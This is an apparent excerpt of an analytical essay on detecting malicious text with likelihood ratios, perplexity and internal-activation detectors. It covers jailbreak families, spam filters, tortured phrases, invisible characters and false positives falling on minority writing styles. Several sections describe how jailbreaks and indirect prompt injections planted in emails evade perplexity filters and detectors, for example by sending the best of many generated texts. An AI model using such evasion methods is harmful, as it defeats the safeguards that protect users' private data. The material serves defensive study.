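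If an inspector records volumes instead, the density becomes 2 / (3x). That is about 0.83 for the large cube and 3.33 for the small one, so the large cube now looks four times as rare, even though the cubes are the same.

The LR avoids this problem. Suppose a rival factory makes cubes with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 throughout. The LR in favour of the rival is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 for the small cube and 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 for the large one. Switching to volumes divides both factories' densities by the same factor, 3x², which cancels in the ratio.

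Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem is general. For any continuous distribution whose density is positive everywhere, and almost any choice of scores, some reversible re-encoding gives each point its chosen score as its density. Re-encoding can therefore put a rarity ranking in any order. The proof assumes a perfect model, so better training cannot solve the problem.

The argument is weaker for text, which consists of discrete symbols, because giving each text a new, unique name doesn't change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction doesn't apply directly, but they point to similar choices in how software divides language into units. For example, a filter that ignores capital letters adds the probability of "URGENT" to that of "urgent", so the capitalized word is no longer rare.

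Perplexity is more vulnerable than total probability because it also depends on how many tokens the tokeniser splits a text into. A ratio of two whole-text probabilities involves no division by the number of tokens.

### What a test for outliers establishes

Low density is still useful for testing whether a text is an outlier. Zhang and Wischik call this use "entirely reasonable" and point out that standard significance tests rest on the same idea. The tester assumes that a text comes from the legitimate distribution and rejects that assumption if the text would be too improbable. If the reference distribution is accurate, the cut-off fixes the share of legitimate texts that fail, whatever attackers do.

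A text that fails is either one of those rare legitimate texts or something from outside the reference distribution. The outside source might be an attacker, a speaker of a language that the operator left out, someone who pasted in a spreadsheet, or someone who pressed keys by accident. The test can't distinguish among these possibilities. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related result, that no test can distinguish a known source from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance.

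For some purposes, it is enough to know that a text is an outlier. Bishop wanted to know when a neural network's output might be unreliable because its input differed from the training data, whatever the reason for the difference. A chatbot's operator could similarly treat high perplexity as a sign that the chatbot may misunderstand a message and that a person should perhaps answer it. The operator wouldn't need a model of attackers, because this decision doesn't depend on whether the sender is malicious.

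### Unknown words in a spam filter

Designers of early spam filters had to decide whether a new word was evidence of spam. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter built from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. For each word, the filter divides the number of occurrences in each collection by the number of messages in it. If b is the result for spam and g the result for legitimate mail, the word's score is essentially b / (b + g). Graham doubled the legitimate counts to reduce false positives and kept scores between 0.01 and 0.99. Without the doubling, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.

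Because Graham's spam filter used both his spam and his legitimate mail, an obscure word could be evidence for or against spam. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red on a web page, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in his spam, so it worked as "a kind of password" for reaching him.

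A word found in neither collection has no counts from which to calculate a score. By trial and error, Graham settled on a score of 0.4, equivalent to an LR of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. His filter thus treated never-seen words as mild evidence of innocence, because "spam words tend to be all too familiar". He seems to have used a lower figure at first. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Paul Graham on Fighting Spam* (2002) quotes the same passage with 0.2, and *Spam Filtering’s Last Stand?* (2002) reports that another filter, SpamSieve, moved from 0.2 to 0.4 that November.

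The effect can be large. Graham's filter combined the fifteen words whose scores were farthest from 0.5, treating them as independent. If all fifteen were unknown, the probability of spam would be

0.4¹⁵ / (0.4¹⁵ + 0.6¹⁵) ≈ 0.002

A message of pure gibberish would therefore get through the spam filter unless its headers identified it as spam, but a perplexity filter would very likely stop it. Each way of treating rare wording suits the attackers it was meant to catch. Spammers in 2002 used a narrow, repetitive vocabulary to sell things, while the attack strings in NVIDIA's tests were generated by a program and didn't have to be readable.

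Giving unknown words an innocent score also means that a spammer could disguise a sales pitch by padding it with obscure words, as the Slashdot reader noticed. SpamBayes, a filter based on Graham's ideas, prevented this by giving unknown words a neutral score of 0.5 and ignoring all words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Peters (2003) explained in *Back to language issue (long)* that gibberish then had no effect on the score.

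A message to the project's mailing list, *First result from Gary Robinson's ideas*, proposed a smoother treatment that also covers words with only a few occurrences. If n messages contain a word and its raw score is p, the adjusted score is

f = (a + n × p) / (a × b + n)

where a sets how much weight the starting assumption gets and b is 1 divided by the average score of all words. With n = 0 the formula gives the average score, and as n grows the result approaches the word's own record. Rarity here reduces the filter's reliance on a word and adds no suspicion of its own.

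### Shared rare phrases in authorship comparison

Forensic authorship comparison treats rare wording as strong evidence only when the suspect's known writing shares it. An examiner compares a text of unknown authorship with texts the suspect is known to have written. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the disputed wording if the suspect wrote the text with its probability if someone else did. Examiners use "similarity" for the agreement between the disputed text and the suspect's writing, and "typicality" for how common the shared features are among other possible authors.

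Suppose an anonymous letter contains a phrase that appears in one in 10,000 letters by other people. If the suspect uses it in half of their letters, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000 in favour of the suspect's authorship. If the suspect uses it as rarely as other people do, the LR is 1. If the suspect uses it in only one in 100,000 letters, the LR is 0.1, which favours another author. The phrase is equally rare in other people's letters in all three cases. For a given rate of use by the suspect, a rarer phrase gives a higher LR. A phrase found in a quarter of other people's letters would give an LR of only 2 if the suspect used it in half of theirs.

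A filter that scores rarity measures typicality but not similarity. To measure similarity, the operator would have to compare the message with known attacks.

The examiner also has to choose the right population of other authors. If the suspect comes from a community in which one letter in twenty contains the phrase, and the real author must belong to that community too, the LR falls from 5,000 to 10.

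## Which attacks need rare wording, and what happens when attackers write normally

Rare wording has a large likelihood ratio (LR) when something forces attackers to use it and legitimate writers have no reason to.

The size of the LR depends mostly on how often legitimate writers use the wording. If it appears in 0.001% of their texts instead of 1%, the LR is a thousand times as large. How long the LR stays high depends more on whether attackers need the wording. If they don't, they can drop it as soon as they learn that a filter looks for it.

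### Machine-generated strings and fluent jailbreaks

The machine-generated strings in the tests by NVIDIA and by Jain and colleagues meet both conditions. The program that produces them doesn't have to keep them readable, and hardly anyone else has a reason to type twenty unrelated tokens. But many other attacks on chatbots consist of ordinary sentences.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested windowed perplexity, which scores a message by its most surprising short stretch, on twelve families of jailbreak prompts. Two add a machine-generated string to a request. The others include Zulu translations, persuasive paraphrases, prompts refined by a language model, and jailbreaks from real use.

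AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate (FPR) as the cut-off moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate text, with ties counting as half. Suppose two attacks score 9 and 4, and three legitimate texts score 7, 5 and 2. The first attack scores higher than all three legitimate texts and the second scores higher than one, so the attack has the higher score in four of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.67. A filter that scores every attack above every legitimate text has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than legitimate texts.

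The table shows the results for windowed perplexity with four chat models. SAA is one of the two families with machine-generated strings, and the other columns are averages over all twelve families.

| Model | AUROC for SAA | Mean AUROC | Mean detection, 1% FPR target | Mean detection, 5% FPR target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1.000 | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 | 1.000 | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
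| Mistral | 1.000 | 0.588 | 12.3% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 0.726 | 0.521 | 8.5% | 12.1% |

On the first three models, the filter ranked every SAA prompt above every legitimate one and caught all the SAA prompts at both targets. On Vicuna it caught 25.2%. The perfect scores cover limited variety, because all 500 SAA prompts contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the added string.

The averages include SAA, so they overstate the filter's performance on the other eleven families. Without SAA, the mean AUROC is between 0.50 and 0.56, depending on the model. One of those eleven is the second family with machine-generated strings. If the filter ranked that family well too, the remaining ten averaged about 0.5, and perplexity was almost useless for detecting them.

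### A cut-off for the wrong prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether a cut-off set on one collection of harmless prompts works on another. They set it to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, using a sample of 200. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. Dividing the mean detection rate by the ToxicChat FPR gives the LR of a flag if all twelve families are equally common:

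| Model | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Mean detection | LR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3 | 12.2% | 16.4% | 28.6% | 2.3 |
| Mistral | 13.8% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 2.6 |
| Vicuna | 17.4% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 1.3 |

An operator who expected 5% false positives would have had about 12% to 17%. Some error was likely because the cut-off was set using only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely take the rate above about 9%. They also checked whether disguised attacks among the WildChat prompts were responsible, but removing prompts with obvious signs of jailbreaking changed little.

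Setting the cut-off on ToxicChat instead brought the FPR back to about 5%, but mean detection fell to between 12% and 25%, so the LR of a flag was roughly 2 to 5. The LR was between 17 and 21 for SAA alone on the first three models, close to the maximum possible at a 5% FPR, and about 3 for the other eleven families together. A single LR for "jailbreaks" would therefore depend heavily on which families an operator's attackers use.

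### Detectors that look inside the chatbot

*Beyond AUROC* is mainly about detectors that use a chatbot's internal calculations instead of the wording alone. These detectors rank fluent attacks far better than perplexity does. MTK, the most closely studied one, reached a mean AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the model, but it missed many of the attacks that windowed perplexity caught most easily. At a 5% FPR target, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3, despite AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.918.

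A detector can have a high AUROC and a low detection rate. If every attack scored just above 94% of legitimate texts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a cut-off that flags only the top 5% of legitimate texts would catch none of the attacks. MTK's scores for SAA on Llama-2 were similarly bunched, so raising the actual FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection from 11.4% to 100%.

The added strings seem to have caused MTK's misses on the two Llama models. When Tehabsim and colleagues attached SAA strings to 850 different harmful requests, MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the strings, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. A perplexity filter caught prompts containing strings of this kind, so Tehabsim and colleagues recommend perplexity as a complement to internal detectors.

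MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 example prompts, half of them malicious. Replacing 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling SAA raised SAA detection on Llama-3 to 100% but lowered mean detection of the other attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made every result worse, and mean detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Results also varied with the random seed, which controls the choice of examples, among other things. The seeds in MTK's released configuration ranked first among 50 runs by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth, so an operator using a different seed should expect somewhat worse results.

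The three other internal detectors, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, had similar gaps. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model missed more than 80% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family, despite ranking that family well (AUROC of at least 0.85). At the 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Cut-offs set on Dolly also transferred badly to WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, counting windowed perplexity, exceeded the 5% target.

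All of this concerns attackers who submit published prompts and make no attempt to avoid the detector.

### Instructions hidden in emails

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's researchers tested attackers who adapt. The attacker plants an instruction in a user's emails or calendar, telling the assistant that reads them to send the user's private data elsewhere. Three automated methods wrote these instructions. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write natural language.

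In tests on Gemini 1.5, the researchers set a perplexity cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless emails. The filter detected 75% of the Beam Search texts written for Flash and 68.75% of those written for Pro, but none of the Actor Critic or TAP texts for either model. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore about 70 for Beam Search and 0 for the other two methods. These percentages probably come from small samples, since each method produced fewer than 20 texts in the later experiments with Gemini 2.0. The harmless emails were spam without hidden instructions, and the filter might have scored other kinds of email differently.

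For Gemini 2.0, the researchers measured how often an attack succeeded and also escaped the filter. They reported the most successful text from each method:

| Method | No defence | Filter, original texts | Filter, adapted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The second column of figures is for texts written without the filter, and the third is for texts written while it was running. Beam Search succeeded 97.8% of the time against a filter that had detected about 70% of its texts on the earlier model. This is possible because an attacker can choose which text to send. If a filter has a 75% chance of stopping each text, independently, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A detection rate averaged over many texts therefore overstates the protection against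 an attacker who can generate several and send the best one.

For Beam Search and TAP, the adapted texts did worse than the originals. The researchers suspect that the filter gave the automated search a poor signal. This drop in performance offers little protection, because the attacker could use the original texts instead. TAP's original texts already passed the filter almost every time, so they hardly needed adapting.

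### Tortured phrases in research papers

Fabricated research papers contain rare wording for a different reason. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, described papers in which odd synonyms replace established technical terms. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor", and "random forest", a statistical method, becomes "irregular timberland". They thought a skilled scientist was unlikely to rename well-known concepts in their own field, especially while citing papers that use the normal terms.

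Someone who copies a paper has to change its words or plagiarism software will find the match. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer than LLMs* describes how a publisher blamed a large language model for phrases such as "cardiovascular breakdown", meaning heart failure. Cabanac objected that they come from "text spinners", websites that replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus. He could reproduce the phrases with a spinner but not with language models, and the publisher corrected its notice. Copiers who used spinners to avoid plagiarism checks thus produced odd wording that another filter could find, but a copier who uses a language model may escape both.

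Honest authors seldom use such phrases. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found them in two of 101 sampled papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7% for the field. A public tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, found nine more such papers among the 7,375 from the initial search. Even if honest authors had written all eleven, the phrases would appear in only about 0.15% of honest papers. The true figure is probably higher, because the tool finds only phrases already listed.

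Some listed phrases also have innocent uses. "Enormous information" is a tortured form of "big data", but Cabanac and colleagues note that it makes sense in some contexts. A paper about tortured phrases also contains many of them, as *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out about itself, so a person checks the papers that the screener finds. Unlisted phrases are harder to search for. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024), like the perplexity filter, uses a language model's token predictions. It found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured.

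There is some disagreement about translation. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* states that the phrases don't come from being a non-native speaker of English. Cabanac and colleagues had listed misused translation software among the possible causes, along with rewriting and text-generating tools. They also ran an experiment that shows how much an innocent explanation can matter, although it used a detector of machine-generated text and not the phrases themselves. They applied the detector to abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most tortured phrases in their search, and to several comparison groups. Here are the shares that scored at least 0.9 out of 1:

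| Abstracts | Number | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious articles, accepted within 30 days | 389 | 81.0% |
| Elsevier articles from 2021 | 139,236 | 3.0% |
| Well-edited mathematics abstracts | 50 | 0% |
| The same, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese abstracts, translated into English | 50 | 36% |

High scores were 27 times as common among the suspicious articles as among Elsevier articles in general, but only 2.25 times as common as among translated Chinese abstracts. The smaller ratio is probably more relevant, because nearly all the articles that the journal accepted within 30 days had authors at institutions in mainland China, and some of those authors may have used translation software. Both ratios are only a rough guide to a likelihood ratio, since Cabanac and colleagues chose the suspicious articles by how quickly the journal had accepted them and had not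 established that each was fraudulent.

They therefore read individual papers. One, on nursing after heart valve replacement, contained a garbled description of a water-leak detector along with its circuit diagram, both taken from an electronics website. A plagiarised diagram is much harder to attribute to translation than a strange phrase is.

Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", found in nearly two dozen articles, was a "fingerprint" of paper mills, companies that sell fabricated papers. Alexander Magazinov suggested that software had misread a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" stood beside "electron microscopy", and that a network of fraudsters in Iran had then copied the result. Retraction Watch's *Was nonsense ‘vegetative electron microscopy’ phrase a Farsi typo?* (2025) offered a possible innocent explanation, a typing error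 in Farsi. According to ZME Science, the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Most of the articles had authors from Iran, which fits both explanations equally well.

AI systems may now be a third source of the phrase. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil" that AI systems have preserved and reinforced. If a chatbot can insert it while improving somebody's English, honest authors will use it more often and its LR will fall, even if paper mills use it as often as before.

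### Invisible characters

Some characters in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, are invisible. Attackers can use them to hide content from human readers while software still processes it. People writing plain English have almost no reason to type these characters, so in plain English text they can be strong evidence of malicious intent.

Invisible characters are part of normal spelling in Persian. The zero-width non-joiner keeps neighbouring letters from connecting but adds no space between them, and careful writers use it in many common verb forms and plurals. In several Indic scripts, including Bengali and Malayalam, invisible joiners control whether consonants merge.

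Suppose, with invented numbers, that invisible characters appear in 30% of a certain kind of attack in any language, in 0.01% of legitimate English messages and in 60% of legitimate Persian ones. Their likelihood ratio is then 3,000 in English and 0.5 in Persian. A filter that ignored language would treat ordinary Persian spelling as a sign of attack, even though in this example it is slight evidence that a message is legitimate.

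A better rule would depend on the surrounding characters. A non-joiner is normal between two Persian letters but odd between two English ones. Ordinary English text can still contain invisible characters, because software uses an invisible joiner to build some emoji, such as families, out of several simpler ones. Text copied from a web page may also include invisible characters without the writer knowing.

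An operator could delete the zero-width characters without accusing anyone. That works well for most English text, but it would misspell Persian words and split the family emoji into separate people.

### Scammers who want to look implausible

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) that some attackers choose to be easy to recognise. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but answering each reply takes work, and most people who reply to a plausible scam will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so those who still reply are more likely to pay.

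The scammer thus has the same problem as the operator of a filter, which is to find a few targets in a large population without too many false positives. If a share d of N recipients would eventually pay, the profit is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

where t is the share of these people who reply, f is the share of everyone else who replies, G is the gain from a victim and C is the cost of a wasted conversation. The scam makes money only if

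t / f > ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

The left-hand side is a likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a reply indicates that the sender of the reply will pay.

In an invented example, an attacker emails a million people, of whom 100 would pay $2,000 each. A plausible email gets replies from 80% of those 100 and 1% of everyone else. An implausible one gets replies from 50% of the 100 and 0.01% of everyone else.

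| Email | Replies from people who would pay | Other replies | Profit if C = $20 | Profit if C = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 9,999 | −$39,980 | $150,001 |
| Implausible | 50 | about 100 | about $98,000 | about $99,900 |

If each wasted conversation costs the scammer $20, only the implausible email is profitable, but at $1 the plausible one earns more. Software that conducts the conversations could lower the cost in this way and remove much of the reason for telling an absurd story. Herley models scammers' incentives but doesn't establish how many scammers reason like this.

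It also explains implausible stories better than rare wording. The story of an official with a frozen fortune is so familiar that a language model may predict it quite easily. A perplexity filter might therefore give it an ordinary score, although a filter that checks for that story could recognise it.

Scammers no longer need good English to write a convincing email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, late 2024) reports an experiment with about a hundred participants. About 54% clicked a link in emails that a language model had written and personalised without human help. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing emails. The experiment didn't measure perplexity, so it doesn't give a likelihood ratio. The results suggest that phishers can give up clumsy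 wording without losing clicks, since the fluent emails got far more clicks than the generic ones.

### When attackers stop using rare wording

A sign of suspicious text may become less useful soon after it is published. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of scientific papers and found that "delve" became much less common soon after early 2024, when people pointed out that ChatGPT overuses it. They infer that some authors began to select or edit the chatbot's output. "Significant", another word ChatGPT uses unusually often, kept becoming more common. An attacker who loses money whenever a filter stops a message has at least as much reason as these academics to change a few words.

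In the worked case, 80% of attacks contain rare wording. Suppose the attackers learn about the filter and this falls to 5%, while legitimate writers carry on as before. The pooled LR becomes

0.05 / 0.0195 ≈ 2.6

down from 41. The filter still flags about 19,500 legitimate messages, but it now catches 5 of the 100 attacks instead of 80.

For an operator who knows which style a writer uses, the LR is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 in the majority style. In the minority style it is

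0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

where it used to be 4. Rare wording in a minority-style message now favours innocence. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 9,999 beforehand, they are 1 to 39,996 after the filter has flagged the message. The filter's software has not changed, and neither has anything that minority-style writers do. The reversal happens as soon as fewer than 20% of attacks contain rare wording, because that is the rate among legitimate minority-style messages. The pooled LR stays above 1 until the figure falls below 1.95%, so an operator who looked only at the pooled LR would go on treating these writers' wording as suspicious.

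Passing the filter also becomes weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. Before the change, ordinary wording appeared in 20% of attacks and 98.05% of legitimate messages, an LR of about 0.2, so passing the filter divided the odds of an attack by about five. Afterwards the LR is 0.95 / 0.9805, or about 0.97, so passing barely changes the odds.

The filter could still be worth keeping, even though it catches hardly anyone. Attackers in this example avoid rare wording because of the filter, and they might return to it if the operator switched the filter off. If machine-generated strings are their most effective attack, a filter that makes those strings unusable forces them to use something weaker. To measure that benefit, the operator would have to compare the harm attackers do with the filter running to the harm they would do without it, because a count of caught attacks doesn't include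 the attacks that the filter deters.

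## How overlapping styles force more false positives on some writers

In the worked case, the filter flags 1% of legitimate messages in the majority style and 20% of those in the minority style. The amount of overlap between attack text and each group's legitimate text determines whether a better filter could remove this difference and still catch 80% of attacks.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of texts:

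TV = max over all sets S of |P(S | attack) − P(S | legitimate)|

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. When S is the set of texts that a filter flags, the difference inside the bars is the filter's detection rate minus its false positive rate (FPR). No filter can make this difference larger than the TV.

The imaginary service that allows only four messages makes the calculation easy:

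| Message | Legitimate writers | Attackers | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at six" | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| "Please confirm your account" | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| "The meeting was inquorate" | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| "xq7 zzv kpl" | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 28% |

The gap between the detection rate and the FPR is widest when we flag every message that attackers send more often than legitimate writers do. Here, those are the account message and the gibberish. Flagging both catches 79% of attacks and wrongly flags 7% of legitimate messages, so the TV is 0.79 − 0.07 = 0.72. Flagging a third message would raise the FPR more than the detection rate.

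Schnell uses TV to find the lowest possible error rate when half of all texts come from each source. A filter is wrong when it flags a legitimate writer's message or passes an attacker's. It makes the fewest errors by assigning each message to the more likely sender. Each message then adds half of the smaller of its probabilities under the two sources to the average error. Those smaller probabilities sum to 28%, so the lowest possible error rate is 14%.

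The general formula follows from the fact that the smaller of two numbers a and b is (a + b − |a − b|) / 2. Summing this over all texts gives 1 − TV, because each distribution adds up to 1 and half the sum of the absolute differences is the TV. Therefore

minimum average error at equal priors = (1 − TV) / 2

A better classifier can bring a filter closer to this minimum but never below it. Schnell describes the overlap as a property of the statistical experiment, not of "the ingenuity of the classifier".

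Equal priors are unrealistic for a service where one message in 10,000 is an attack. A filter that passed everything there would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use a version that needs no priors:

FPR + share of attacks missed ≥ 1 − TV

In the four-message service, the best filter's 7% and 21% add up to exactly 28%.

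TV also limits the AUROC. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note that the curve of detection rate against FPR can never rise above FPR + TV, or above 1. The area under that ceiling is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² / 2

For the four messages, the upper bound is 0.96, while the best possible filter reaches 0.87. Sadasivan and colleagues study how to detect machine-written text, but their result holds for any two distributions, including attack text and the writing of one person or group.

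Total variation distance (TV) limits how well a filter can separate attacks in general from legitimate text, while the likelihood ratio (LR) measures the evidence in a particular text. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of attacks and never in legitimate text. Its LR is infinite, so one occurrence is enough to identify an attack, but the phrase adds only 0.001 to the TV.

### The limit for each group

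The same reasoning works for any single group of legitimate writers. Let TV(g) be the distance between attack text and the legitimate text of group g. A filter's flagged texts are one of the sets that compete for the maximum in the definition, so

detection rate − FPR(g) ≤ TV(g)

and therefore

FPR(g) ≥ detection rate − TV(g)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) proves this for groups of students and software that looks for AI-written essays. The proof doesn't depend on how the detection works, so it applies equally to a perplexity cut-off, a trained classifier or a moderator who sees only the text.

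In the worked case, the filter observes only whether a message contains rare wording. Rare wording appears in 80% of attacks, so the TV is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 for the majority style and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for the minority style. A rule that detects 80% of attacks must have an FPR of at least

0.80 − 0.79 = 1% in the majority style

0.80 − 0.60 = 20% in the minority style

The filter already achieves both minimums. The minority's minimum is higher because its legitimate messages look more like attacks in the one respect the filter measures.

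At other detection rates the TV limit is correct but too optimistic. Below 80%, the best a rule can do with this observation is to flag a random share of the messages with rare wording. Above 80%, it has to flag all of those messages and some with ordinary wording too:

| Required detection rate | Majority FPR, TV limit | Majority FPR, best possible | Minority FPR, TV limit | Minority FPR, best possible |
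|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 50.5% | 30% | 60% |

Detecting 40% of attacks from this observation alone would falsely flag one in ten messages from minority-style writers. An operator who relied only on the TV limit might wrongly conclude that this detection rate was possible without falsely flagging anyone.

Operators of real services also have trouble measuring the total variation distance (TV) between attacks and a group's legitimate texts. If a classifier has accuracy *a* on an equal mixture of the two, the TV is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 80% therefore means a TV of at least 0.60, but the TV could be 0.95 if the classifier is poor. Garland points out that only an upper limit on TV would prove that a group's false positive rate must be high, and this method gives a lower limit. Garland recommends running the detector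 on texts that members of each group are known to have written and counting the false flags.

### What pooling hides

The worked case has 999,900 legitimate messages. Splitting them by style gives the following counts, rounded to whole messages:

| | Majority style | Minority style | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages | 949,905 | 49,995 | 999,900 |
| False flags | 9,499 | 9,999 | 19,498 |
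| FPR | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| LR of a flag | 80 | 4 | 41 |

If everyone writes equally often, 5% of legitimate writers receive about 51% of the false flags. The pooled false positive rate of 1.95% is close to the majority's rate because the majority writes most of the messages, so an operator who sees only the pooled rate has no reason to suspect that the minority's rate is 20%.

A moderator who opens a flagged message can often recognise the writer's style, and should then use a likelihood ratio of 80 for the majority style or 4 for the minority style instead of the pooled 41. The pooled figure would understate the evidence against a majority-style message by about half and overstate it tenfold for a minority-style message.

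The pooled LR also depends on each style's share of legitimate messages. If minority-style writers sent 20% of those messages instead of 5%, the pooled FPR would be 4.8% and the pooled LR about 17, although the LR for each style would stay the same.

The minority's 20% is an average. Every minority-style writer may use rare wording in one message out of five, or a fifth of them may use it in every message while the others never do. In the second case, the filter flags every message from that fifth.

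Garland has a separate result for operators who want to protect each individual. If no writer's FPR may exceed some cap, then

detection rate ≤ cap + TV between attack text and the nearest writer

Suppose one legitimate writer uses rare wording in 80% of messages, just as attackers do. The total variation distance (TV) between that writer's wording and the attackers' is then 0, so capping every writer's false positive rate at 1% would limit the filter to detecting 1% of attacks. In Garland's illustration, the legitimate writer closest to the attackers has a TV of 0.05, so the same cap would allow the filter to detect at most 6%.

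A large service will probably have a few such writers, so guaranteeing a low false positive rate for every individual would greatly reduce detection. A related result is that if a share s of writers are within a total variation distance of δ from the text that the detector looks for, the average false positive rate is at least s × (detection rate − δ). With s = 10%, δ = 0.05 and a detection rate of 80%, the average is at least 7.5%. Garland chose these numbers to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured them directly.

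### What "unavoidable" means

The 20% false positive rate is the minimum for a filter that checks only whether wording is rare and must catch 80% of attacks, as long as attackers write as they do now. Changing any of these conditions changes that minimum.

A yes-or-no answer about rarity discards most of what is in a message. No filter can extract more from that answer, but one that reads the full text might do better, because the total variation distance (TV) between attackers' and legitimate writers' full texts is at least 0.60 and may be much higher. Even if a filter used the whole text perfectly, some overlap would probably remain, because attackers and legitimate writers can send the same sentence.

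The minimum FPR also depends on how attackers write. If only 5% of attacks contained rare wording, the TV would be 0.04 for the majority style and 0.15 for the minority style. Detecting 80% of attacks would then force an FPR of at least 76% on the majority and 65% on the minority. The majority now has the higher minimum because attackers write more like the majority. A filter this inaccurate would be useless, so the operator would presumably give up the 80% target.

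Garland distinguishes two reasons why detection can be hard. AI systems may come to write more like people in general, which makes everyone harder to tell apart from them. But even if AI systems never improved, some students' writing might already resemble AI output. Better detectors can't remove that overlap if they are given only one finished text. Attacks can be hard to detect for the same two reasons: a scammer can learn to write like a bank, and a dialect can share features with attack text even when attackers stay the same.

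Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, give a similar account of hiring and lending decisions. They assume that observed features, such as test scores, are noisy measures of qualities like ability. If the measures are noisier for one group, good and bad candidates in that group are harder to tell apart, even if they differ just as much in those qualities as candidates in other groups.

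A reference model built mostly from majority-style text may be a noisy measure of minority-style wording. It can detect that a minority-style message is unusual, but not whether the wording is normal for its writer. Part of the overlap would then come from how the filter measures wording, and better measurement could reduce it.

### Ways to lower the minority's false positive rate

The simplest way to lower the minority's FPR is to accept fewer detections. If the filter flagged a random half of the messages with rare wording, the minority's FPR would fall from 20% to 10%, but the filter would catch 40 of the 100 attacks instead of 80. Flagging one in twenty of those messages would lower the minority's FPR to 1% but catch only four attacks. The majority's FPR would fall by the same proportion, so minority-style writers would still be twenty times as likely to be falsely flagged as majority-style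 writers. An operator who has a detailed rarity score can raise the cut-off instead of flagging at random, which may miss fewer attacks.

Treating each style separately can reduce false flags while missing far fewer attacks. Suppose the operator ignores rare wording in minority-style messages and leaves the filter unchanged for everyone else. Minority-style messages contain 5 of the 100 attacks, and the filter was catching 4 of those. It now misses those 4 but still catches 76 others. The change removes 9,999 false flags, or about 2,500 for each additional attack missed.

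However, this works only while few attackers use the minority style. If all of them adopted it, the filter would catch none. The style may not be difficult to imitate, since grammatical rules like Yang's can do it automatically. The operator also has to know each writer's style. Software that infers it from the text will make mistakes, and some people would rather not disclose their language background.

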